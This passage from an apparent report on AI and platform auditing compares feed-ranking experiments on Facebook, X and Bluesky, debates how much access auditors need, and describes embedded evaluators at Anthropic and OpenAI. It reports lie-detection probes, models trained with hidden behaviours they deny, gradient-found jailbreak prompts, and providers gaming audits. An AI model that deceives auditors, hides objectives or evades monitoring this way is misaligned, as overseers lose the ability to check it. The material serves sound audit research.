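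Cunningham also argues that the experiments provide little evidence about social media's total effect on the country. They changed the feeds of individual participants, who answered the survey an average of about six weeks later, while their friends, politicians and newspapers carried on as before. He guesses that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times larger than such an experiment would measure. Multiplying 0.03 standard deviations by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6, compared with a rise of about 1.1 standard deviations in US affective polarization over 40 years.

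This calculation starts from roughly the largest effect the experiments allow, so it shows that they don't rule out a large total effect, but it isn't evidence for one. Cunningham himself doubts that social media is the main cause of polarization. It had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to be online.

### The 63 emergency changes

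While the experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook, which it called "break glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about the election. Guess and colleagues did not report them. The full list is still secret, but Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that he helped write. Some demoted posts that Facebook's software classified as likely hate speech or incitement, with larger demotions for posts given a higher probability. Others demoted low-quality news publishers or posts containing keywords about voter fraud. Meta withdrew several of these measures in late November and December and brought them back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.

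The changes matter because the ranked feed was the control condition. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which suggested that the algorithm protected users from misinformation. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than at other times. They argue that the emergency changes may therefore account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

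A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. Untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the ranked feed and 2.6 × 1.688 = 4.4% of the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 2.6 ÷ 0.76 = 3.4%, which is 22% below the chronological feed. If the changes applied only from 3 November, for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 3.0%, which is 32% below. The ordinary algorithm would still show less content from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed, but its advantage would shrink by about half in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

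The 24% is a weak estimate because it comes from comparing periods without a control group, so it includes any change in what people posted around the election. The two studies also used different measures. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from any source with two or more reports for misinformation.

Guess and colleagues stand by their results, according to Jackson. They had already warned in their paper that comparing against a different ranking system might have produced different findings. They accept that the emergency changes limit how widely the results apply but deny that the changes invalidate them.

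Both sides have a point. The Facebook experiment is sound evidence about the feed Meta ran in late 2020, but poor evidence about the feed it runs when there is no emergency, which is the one people usually mean when they argue about "the algorithm". A drug trial would have the same problem if the hospital improved its usual treatment halfway through. Because patients were assigned at random, the trial would still fairly compare the drug with the treatment the other patients received. But it would no longer show how the drug compares with the old treatment, which other hospitals may still be using.

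The dispute began over misinformation, but it also affects the null results on attitudes. The post-election surveys took place in November and December, when Meta had made its ranked feed less inflammatory than usual. If the ordinary feed is more polarizing, taking users off it might have had an effect that the experiment couldn't detect.

Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could improve its algorithm because it knows it is being studied. They offer no evidence that Meta did so, and the election is enough to explain the changes. A dated list of changes would have settled much of the dispute, because the researchers could have compared the feeds separately before and after each change.

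### X's algorithm, on and off

In 2023, X let every user choose between a "For you" tab, which its algorithm fills and ranks, and a "Following" tab, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned US users to one tab or the other, paid them to keep using it for about seven weeks that summer, and surveyed them before and after. Of the 4,965 who finished, 3,759 had been using the "For you" tab beforehand and 1,206 the "Following" tab.

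The study therefore contains two experiments. The first compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The second compares people who switched the algorithm off with people who kept it on. The Meta experiments included only the second kind of comparison.

| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
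|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140* | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111* | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.083* | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123* | +0.007 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.124* | +0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | +0.002 |
| Low well-being | +0.033 | +0.010 |

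An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. In percentage terms, 25.2% of those who switched the algorithm on thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shares with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 40.9% and 33.4%, respectively.

Results in two groups can differ only by chance even when one is significant and the other isn't, so the asymmetry needs its own test. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined opinions in the last column would have moved by −0.124. They moved by +0.017, a difference of 0.141. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.049 for that difference, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

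Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed users more conservative posts than their chronological feeds did (17.1% of posts compared with 14.6%), more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts remain in their feeds after they switch it off. To check this, the researchers recorded what each person's chronological feed would contain after the experiment. Conservative accounts supplied 9 percentage points more of that feed for people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm on than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

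This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the asymmetry. The 9-point estimate comes from the minority of participants who installed a browser extension, and its confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5. In another subsample, the share of people following any account classed as conservative rose only from 8.0% to 11.7%. That increase seems too small to change the average feed by 9 points, so probably either the estimate is too high or the two measures count different accounts.

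The study also didn't have anyone switch the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off were a different group from those who switched it on, and had chosen the algorithm or never changed the default. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the two groups might also differ in ways the survey missed, such as how easily an unfamiliar feed sways them.

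### What removing a cause can show

A null result from removing a suspected cause doesn't show that the cause did no harm, because its effects can persist after it is removed. Suppose an algorithm leads a new user to follow ten hostile accounts, each of which posts once a day, and also adds two hostile posts a day from strangers. The user now sees twelve hostile posts a day, all because of the algorithm. If an auditor switches it off, the user still sees the ten posts from the followed accounts, so the measured effect is only two posts a day instead of twelve.

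The test does correctly show whether switching the algorithm off now would help this user, and it would help a little. A regulator choosing a remedy needs to know this, and the Meta experiments are good evidence that a chronological feed, on its own and within three months, is a poor remedy for polarization. But a court deciding whether the algorithm caused the harm would need to know what happens to people who never had it.

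An auditor can study the effect of a suspected cause by adding it for people who have not been exposed to it. This is harder to justify ethically than reducing exposure, so Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it. They warned that increasing and reducing it might not have equal and opposite effects. Gauthier and colleagues could test both adding and removing the algorithmic feed because it was already X's default.

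Persistence may explain some of Meta's null results, since most participants had chosen their friends and pages long before the experiments. If so, we might expect larger effects on newer members, but Nyhan and colleagues found no difference by how long people had been on Facebook. This is some evidence against the explanation, though even recent members may have had time to follow many pages and join groups.

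Having people leave a platform avoids the problem, because it removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which quitting Facebook for a month reduced political polarization. Cunningham is unconvinced, because the experiment's measure of polarization included how often people had recently seen news that favoured their own side, which falls when they leave Facebook. Dropping that item halved the effect and left it statistically insignificant. The experiment's two measures of affective polarization showed no significant change either.

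### Comparison with the browser extensions

Affective polarization on X stayed the same when people switched the algorithm off and when they switched it on, so persistence can't explain the result. The browser-extension studies did find changes in affective polarization.

| Test | Platform | What changed | Time before the survey | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's three experiments | Facebook, Instagram | Chronological feed, no reshares, or fewer like-minded sources | About six weeks on average | None detected, to within about 0.03 standard deviations |
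| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm on or off | Seven weeks | None detected, to within about 0.04 (combined with partisanship) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Hostile posts moved down or added | About a week | About 2 points of warmth toward the other party, in the expected directions |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | Five new ranking methods | Several months | Fell by 0.027 |

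The platform's involvement probably does not explain the split. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X and found no effect on affective polarization, just as the academics working with Meta had. Meta influenced its experiments more by refusing to allow new kinds of ranking, so they never tested the kind of change that later seemed to work.

The results also conflict less than they seem to. An effect of 0.027 is within the margin of error of both the Meta experiments and the X experiment, so all the results could reflect the same small effect. The extension study by Piccardi and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the rest. If people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 points, a change of 2.11 points is about 0.1 standard deviations, well outside Meta's margin. But that estimate is imprecise, so the true effect could be much smaller.

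If that effect is real, the best explanation is that the extension changed far more of the content that matters. It removed about 15 hostile political posts a day, while reducing like-minded sources on Facebook removed only about 1.2 uncivil posts a day. The two studies defined hostility differently, but that is unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap. The chronological feed cut uncivil content on Facebook by 43%, a larger change, but it also added political and untrustworthy content, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

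Politics made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, compared with nearly half of the posts shown to participants in the 2023 study of X. Cutting hostile political posts by the same percentage therefore removes much more from an X feed than from a Facebook feed.

The length of the experiment might also matter. The extension on X changed people's feelings within days, as Beckwith notes, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Effects clear after a week might fade as people get used to a new feed, which would fit the smaller effect that Stray and colleagues found after several months. But they also used different ranking methods, and their extension reached only a small part of most people's social media use. Moving hostile posts down on X for six months, with a survey every few weeks, would show whether the effect fades. Doing the same on Facebook would show how much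 the effect depends on the platform.

The comparison also depends on which outcomes are measured. X's algorithm changed opinions about a war and a criminal investigation but not feelings about the parties, so an audit that measured only affective polarization would have missed the algorithm's main political effect. Feelings about the parties are long-established, whereas many people were still forming a view of the news.

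Researchers who build the feeds themselves can prevent a company from changing the control group's ranking rules partway through an experiment. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports an eight-week experiment during the 2024 US election on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own feeds. It randomly assigned 2,000 partisans to one of three feeds built by the researchers: a chronological feed, a feed that imitated the engagement-based ranking of the big platforms, or a feed that gave less weight to politically extreme users. The engagement-based feed amplified toxic and hostile political posts, and the feed that gave extreme users less weight reduced this without making the platform less enjoyable, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic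 content* (2026). The experiment can't show what Facebook's or X's own algorithm does, because its engagement-based feed is only an imitation.

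## How much access an audit needs

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm using only a setting available to every user, while the academics who worked with Meta needed the company's staff to run their analyses. Both teams ran randomised experiments, so the strength of an audit doesn't depend only on how much of the system the auditor can inspect. Still, most of the debate about access has been about whether auditors need to inspect a system's internals.

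### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor can't audit a model rigorously by only sending inputs and reading outputs, partly because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would push the model towards a harmful output (the *gradient*) and follow the most promising changes. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed chatbots by using gradients to find prompts that made a model with public weights produce harmful outputs, then trying the same prompts on the closed ones.

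Internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. Black-box testing can only collect examples in which it doesn't. An auditor with internal access can train a small program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model is less likely to be using that information, although a better program might still find it.

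Two further objections matter especially for testing mitigations. With ordinary black-box access, an auditor can't test a model separately from the filters around it, and so can't tell which of them stopped a harmful answer. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades the public or regulators to stop looking for problems.

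### The case for starting with black-box access

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that whether an auditor gets more should depend on the question under study. They compare black-box access with what a company might offer instead, such as its training data, its training procedure or the model's design without the weights. None of these determines how the system behaves, because the same data and design can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness.

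Such material can still show an auditor where to look. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. An auditor who had seen the formula could have questioned it earlier.

Black-box tests are also practical. A regulator can use one test on many companies' systems and repeat it after each update, without knowing how the systems work. The test exposes little of a company's technology, whereas each further kind of access carries a risk. The training procedure may be a company's most valuable trade secret, training data can contain personal information, and someone who learns how a safeguard works may find a way around it.

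To decide when an auditor needs more, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor states a requirement and decides which side has to prove its case. Suppose a hiring program may select two groups at rates that differ by at most 5 percentage points. It selects about half of all applicants, and the auditor has 200 results from each group. The standard error of the measured gap is then:

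√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.05, or 5 points

If the auditor has to prove a breach at the usual 5% level, the measured gap must exceed 5 + 1.645 × 5 = 13.2 points. If the company has to prove compliance, the measured gap must be below 5 − 8.2 = −3.2 points, which is impossible, so the company would need at least 542 results per group to have any chance of passing. A company therefore benefits from withholding data under the first rule and from supplying more under the second. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's law on hiring software calls for statistically significant audits but doesn't specify which rule applies.

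Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than they seem to. They accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions and may not show how to correct a fault. The two groups differ mainly on whether deep access should be the default for a high-stakes audit or the auditor should have to justify each additional level of access. An auditor who modifies the system can often justify more access easily, because the audit needs a control condition.

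### Three levels of access

"Black-box" and "white-box" describe only what an auditor can do with the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also considers what the developer tells the auditor and how long the auditor has. It combines all three into levels, each including everything in the level before.

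| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers and written reasoning, versions saved during training, a version not trained to refuse, safety filters that the auditor can switch off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, word probabilities, the filters' verdicts | Internal activity and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines, direct tests of the filters |
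| Information | The model's standing instructions and tools, topics in its training data, its safeguards and how well the filters perform, brief statements about internal tests | Tool configurations, how the developer ran its internal tests | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, the thresholds at which filters act |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

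The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. Time is particularly important for fine-tuning, because finding settings that work can take weeks. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers share their code and settings so auditors don't have to start from nothing.

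Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, the middle level. Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box access, or "de facto" white-box access if the auditor works through a remote service without holding the weights. They differ only in their labels, but this makes "grey-box" ambiguous, so an audit report also needs to include whether the auditor could retrain the model and whether the developer's usual restrictions on training data applied.

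Even the first level of access gives an auditor more than the public gets. The auditor can send the same prompts with a safety filter on and off, or compare versions saved before and after safety training, without seeing any weights. This largely answers the objection that black-box auditors can't distinguish a model's behavior from the effects of its filters.

Deeper access brings risks. People have used word probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture. An auditor's notes on how to get past a safeguard would help an attacker, and a malicious auditor could plan a cyberattack with a version of the model that never refuses. Auditors who work for several developers might pass one developer's know-how to another. The developer also has to find staff to supervise the auditors. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries,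 such as temporary accounts, logs of what each auditor opens, and a single employee to handle the auditor's requests. They think the leading companies could already provide the second level of access.

### What more access buys

These levels come from expert judgement and current practice, and don't show how much each one improves an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this for three tasks. They trained small neural networks, called *probes*, to carry out the audits. They varied the probes' access to the model, from its final answer, through its raw score or word probabilities, to its internal layers, beginning with the one nearest the output. They also varied the amount of data, measured in queries, and the computing power, represented by the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times.

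The probe's first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The second was to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie. The researchers measured performance on the last two with AUROC, which for lie detection is the chance that the probe gives a random lie a higher suspicion score than a random honest reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

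| Task | Models audited | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04–0.10, given a fairly large probe | Cut the error by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detecting swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
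| Detecting lies | Four language models | The first visible layer added 0.13, later ones 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 with the most data |

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. An auditor can measure it from outputs alone, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. A company that refuses to show its model's internal activity could still allow a good fairness audit by permitting more queries.

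For swapped responses, the probe did no better than chance when it had access only to final answers, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Access to the layer nearest the input helped because that layer still carried traces of the input that later layers had lost.

Lie detection fell in between. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer, the probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98. The value of access also varied between models. From the text of the reply alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, where more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule about how much access an audit needs could therefore be right for one model and wrong for another.

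These scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on, in which the model's instructions told it to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on those lies and 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing, on one unfamiliar kind, in which a model under pressure to avoid harm chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. More transcripts usually slightly lowered scores on unfamiliar lies, and more access did the same for some kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive instead of the deception.

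This is a serious practical problem because an auditor needs examples already known to be lies to train such a probe. The easiest way to get them is to tell the model to lie, but auditors most want to catch lies the model tells without being instructed to.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another, while Charnock and colleagues say that different kinds of access don't seem to be substitutes. The experiments support each view on some tasks, but they varied only how far the auditor could look inside a model. They did not vary access to the weights or training data, which was left for later work, so they don't show whether more queries could replace the ability to retrain a model. More queries couldn't replace retraining in at least one case, because the models that Lee and colleagues trained on Korean and English, and on English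 alone, gave nearly the same outputs until further training revealed the difference.

### Whether auditors can use what they get

More access helps only if the auditor knows how to use it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each version with different tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

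With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its three best tools were black-box methods in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, and they raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier versions, but often lowered it on the harder ones. One of these tools, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

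This is evidence that white-box access doesn't improve every audit, but weaker evidence that auditors don't need it. The agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it sometimes got useful evidence from a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion. The "black-box" tools also let the agent write the beginning of the audited model's answer, which most chatbot apps don't allow. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not.

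### The least access each design needs

The table gives the least access with which someone could run each of the designs covered so far.

| Study design | Least access needed | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a decision model with a new target | Past cases with inputs and outcomes, and knowledge of the original target; not the original model | Whether the new version helps people in use |
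| Reweighting a decision model's data | Training data with group membership, and the training code, or staff who will run the tests | Whether the improvement holds for new applicants |
| Fine-tuning a language model to bring back an ability | Permission to fine-tune without the usual restrictions, which can be remote | Whether the model relearned the ability, unless there is a suitable control |
| Comparing a language model before and after a behavioural fix | Black-box access to both versions | Whether the model recognised the test |
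| Editing a model's internal activity | Power to read and change that activity while the model runs | Whether the edit had other effects |
| Matched pairs on an advertising platform | An advertiser's account, and a setting that turns the mitigation on | How the mitigation works internally |
| Changing a feed through a browser extension | Volunteers' consent; nothing from the platform | What would happen if the platform changed everyone's feed |
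| Switching a platform's ranking on or off | A setting open to users, or else the platform's cooperation | The effect of ranking methods the platform doesn't offer |

Several of the strongest audit designs need little or no access to the system's internals, because the company has already built a switch for the change being tested or the auditor can make the change on the user's side. A company worried about trade secrets could help auditors a good deal without revealing any weights, by keeping the old version of a model available or letting auditors turn a mitigation off on test accounts.

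### Companies that game the audit

All of this assumes that the company shows the auditor the system it actually runs. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. Japanese regulators were searching the library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators' measure of harm improved, while Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

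Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system behaves in practice, though they also list manipulation as a problem for future work. The guarantee holds only if the company can't recognise the auditor or doesn't take advantage of it. When it can, cheating on a fairness audit is cheap. The fewest yes-or-no answers a provider must change to pass is:

answers changed = (true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group

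Suppose an auditor tests a system on 200 people from each of two groups, and the gap between the groups is 0.01 above the limit. The provider can pass by changing 0.01 × 200 = 2 of its 400 answers.

The auditor can catch this by including check questions to which they already know the system's real answers, perhaps because they asked them earlier as an ordinary user. If the provider can't recognise these questions, the chance that it changes at least one of them is:

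chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of answers changed)^(number of check questions)

If the provider changes two answers in 400, an auditor with even 50 check questions will catch it only 22% of the time (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). This is still better than the chance-level result in Goyal and colleagues' second task, where the auditor had no known answers to compare.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit questions inside a longer list. The auditor and provider first agree on, say, 2,000 cases. The provider answers them all and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the answers, which would expose any later change. The auditor then picks 400 at random and collects those answers by *private information retrieval*. In essence, the auditor sends a row of encrypted numbers, with a one in the position they want and zeros everywhere else. The provider, which can't decrypt these numbers, multiplies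 its stored answers by them and adds up the results. The total, which only the auditor can decrypt, is the answer in the chosen position. Each retrieval took between a millisecond and four seconds in their tests, depending on how much data the provider stored.

The encryption prevents a provider from correcting only the answers the auditor will see. What the paper proves about the cost of cheating is weaker than its summary suggests. Its main theorem gives a number of changed answers that is enough to pass with high probability:

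(true gap − allowed gap + safety margin) × size of the smaller group in the full list

The safety margin allows for chance in which questions are drawn. For 400 questions from a balanced list of 2,000 and a 95% chance of passing, the margin is about 0.21, so the formula gives 220 changes instead of two. The theorem shows that 220 would be enough, provided the allowed gap is larger than the margin, but not that the provider needs that many. By changing ten answers, the provider could bring the gap on the full list down to the limit and pass about half the time. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so check questions would be no more likely to reveal the changes.

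The experiments have a related weakness. In seven settings drawn from three datasets, Godinot and colleagues simulated a provider hiding half of its gap. With 50 check questions, the chance of catching it ranged from 3% to 90% under their method, compared with 1.5% to 68% in an ordinary audit. But their published figures imply that the safety margin exceeded the allowed gap in all seven settings, so the formula couldn't apply. They assumed instead that the provider would erase the whole gap, which doubles the share of changed answers and accounts for the improvement in detection. The method makes cheating riskier for a provider that wants to be nearly certain of passing, but a provider willing to risk failing gains almost as much from cheating as before.

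The method also assumes that the agreed list represents the people the system deals with, that a regulator can require the provider to take part, and that the check questions stay secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Godinot et al., 2025) relies on a similar secret. It reports that auditors who know something about the right answers can detect manipulation if the provider doesn't know what they know. Check questions would be harder to use with a chatbot, because its answers vary between runs and a mismatch might not indicate manipulation.

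Other work suggests that no single defence will last. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes an "arms race" between faking compliance and detecting it, and notes that methods for reducing bias can also help a company fake a fair result. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that works through a dishonest auditor. Its method pools results from several auditors and uses each auditor's past reports to check new ones.

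A company that supplies both versions for a comparison could also cheat by providing an "old" version worse than the one people used, which would make its fix look effective. An auditor can guard against this by saving outputs before the change. For example, an auditor could use the replies that the Youth AI Safety Institute collected from ChatGPT in July to check any earlier version that OpenAI later provided.

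*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to show readers how much an auditor took on trust. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth aren't yet feasible. Audits of the leading developers therefore still depend on some honesty from the company, even when the auditor has deep access.

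### Testing a model without taking it away

Companies' fear of leaks is easier to address than their incentive to cheat. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors remote tools for fine-tuning a model or studying its internal activity while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the developer's offices, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rivals regularly try to hire those employees.

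Remote tools normally limit the auditor to tests that the developer has built in. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a more flexible arrangement. The company gives the auditor fake versions of its model and data to use in writing and debugging a test. The company then reads the code and, if it approves, runs it on the real system and returns only the result. The auditor could in principle submit code that retrains the model and reports how the model's score changed.

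This protects the company well, but it also lets the company see the test in advance and refuse it or prepare for it. Journalists had to accept a similar risk when Amsterdam's officials ran their tests on Smart Check. Exploring a system this way is also hard, because auditors often find the most important problems by reading individual outputs they didn't expect.

A *trusted execution environment*, or secure enclave, is a protected area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. It can hide the test from the developer as well as the model from the auditor. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that the chip can also prove to outsiders which program it is running. In the scheme in *Attestable Audits* (2025), the auditor and the developer first check this proof. The developer then sends in the model and the auditor sends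 in the test, both encrypted. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases a single overall result.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, could offer similar guarantees without special hardware. *Proof-of-Guardrail* describes the amount of computation they need as "prohibitive" compared with that of enclaves. But enclaves require both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a properly run test of the model inside one is of little use if the company serves its users a different model.

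The largest models pose a further obstacle because developers train and run them on many chips at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trustworthy report from one chip may not give an auditor enough information. Fine-tuning such a model inside enclaves would require protecting every chip involved. Otherwise, an auditor who retrains the model on the developer's machines has to trust the developer about which model is running on them.

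## What access developers and platforms grant, and what the law requires

Remote tools and secure enclaves help an auditor only if the company agrees to use them. In late 2026, outsiders usually need the developer's invitation to get deeper access to a leading language model than paying customers have, and the developer sets the terms. European Union law gives large online platforms less choice, because it entitles regulators, and sometimes researchers, to data and explanations. But hardly any of these arrangements clearly entitle an outsider to change a system and compare the results.

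### METR's team at Anthropic

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot assessment, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive broader, "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

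Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

An evaluator could do much of that by reading documents and talking to staff. It is less clear whether METR may also retrain a model. Some of Anthropic's employees retrain models as part of their jobs and others never do, so the phrase "employee-like" doesn't settle the question. Retraining also takes computing time, which someone at the company has to approve.

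Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

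METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. They still can't check METR's reasoning, which matters because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The subject was unusually sensitive, since rivals would like to know how Anthropic speeds up its research. An audit of whether a filter reduces harmful answers might need fewer redactions.

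The right to publish is useful even when an evaluator has only documents to review. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

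### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. This account of the terms draws partly on that announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and partly on the assessors' statements, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

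| Assessor | What it will study | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and versions saved during training, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions saved during the run, which it can question, along with transcripts and monitoring records |
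| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Problems that show up in models' internal activity during training | Model internals |

An assessor with saved versions of a model could compare it just before and after a round of safety training. OpenAI also says Apollo will get the tools and computing power for independent testing, and METR may design its own experiments to draw out misbehaviour. But the descriptions of Apollo's and METR's access do not list permission to retrain a model, and Transluce's terms don't mention it. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

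Control over publication varies. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken hearsay but also lets it withhold confirmation of something true and embarrassing. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

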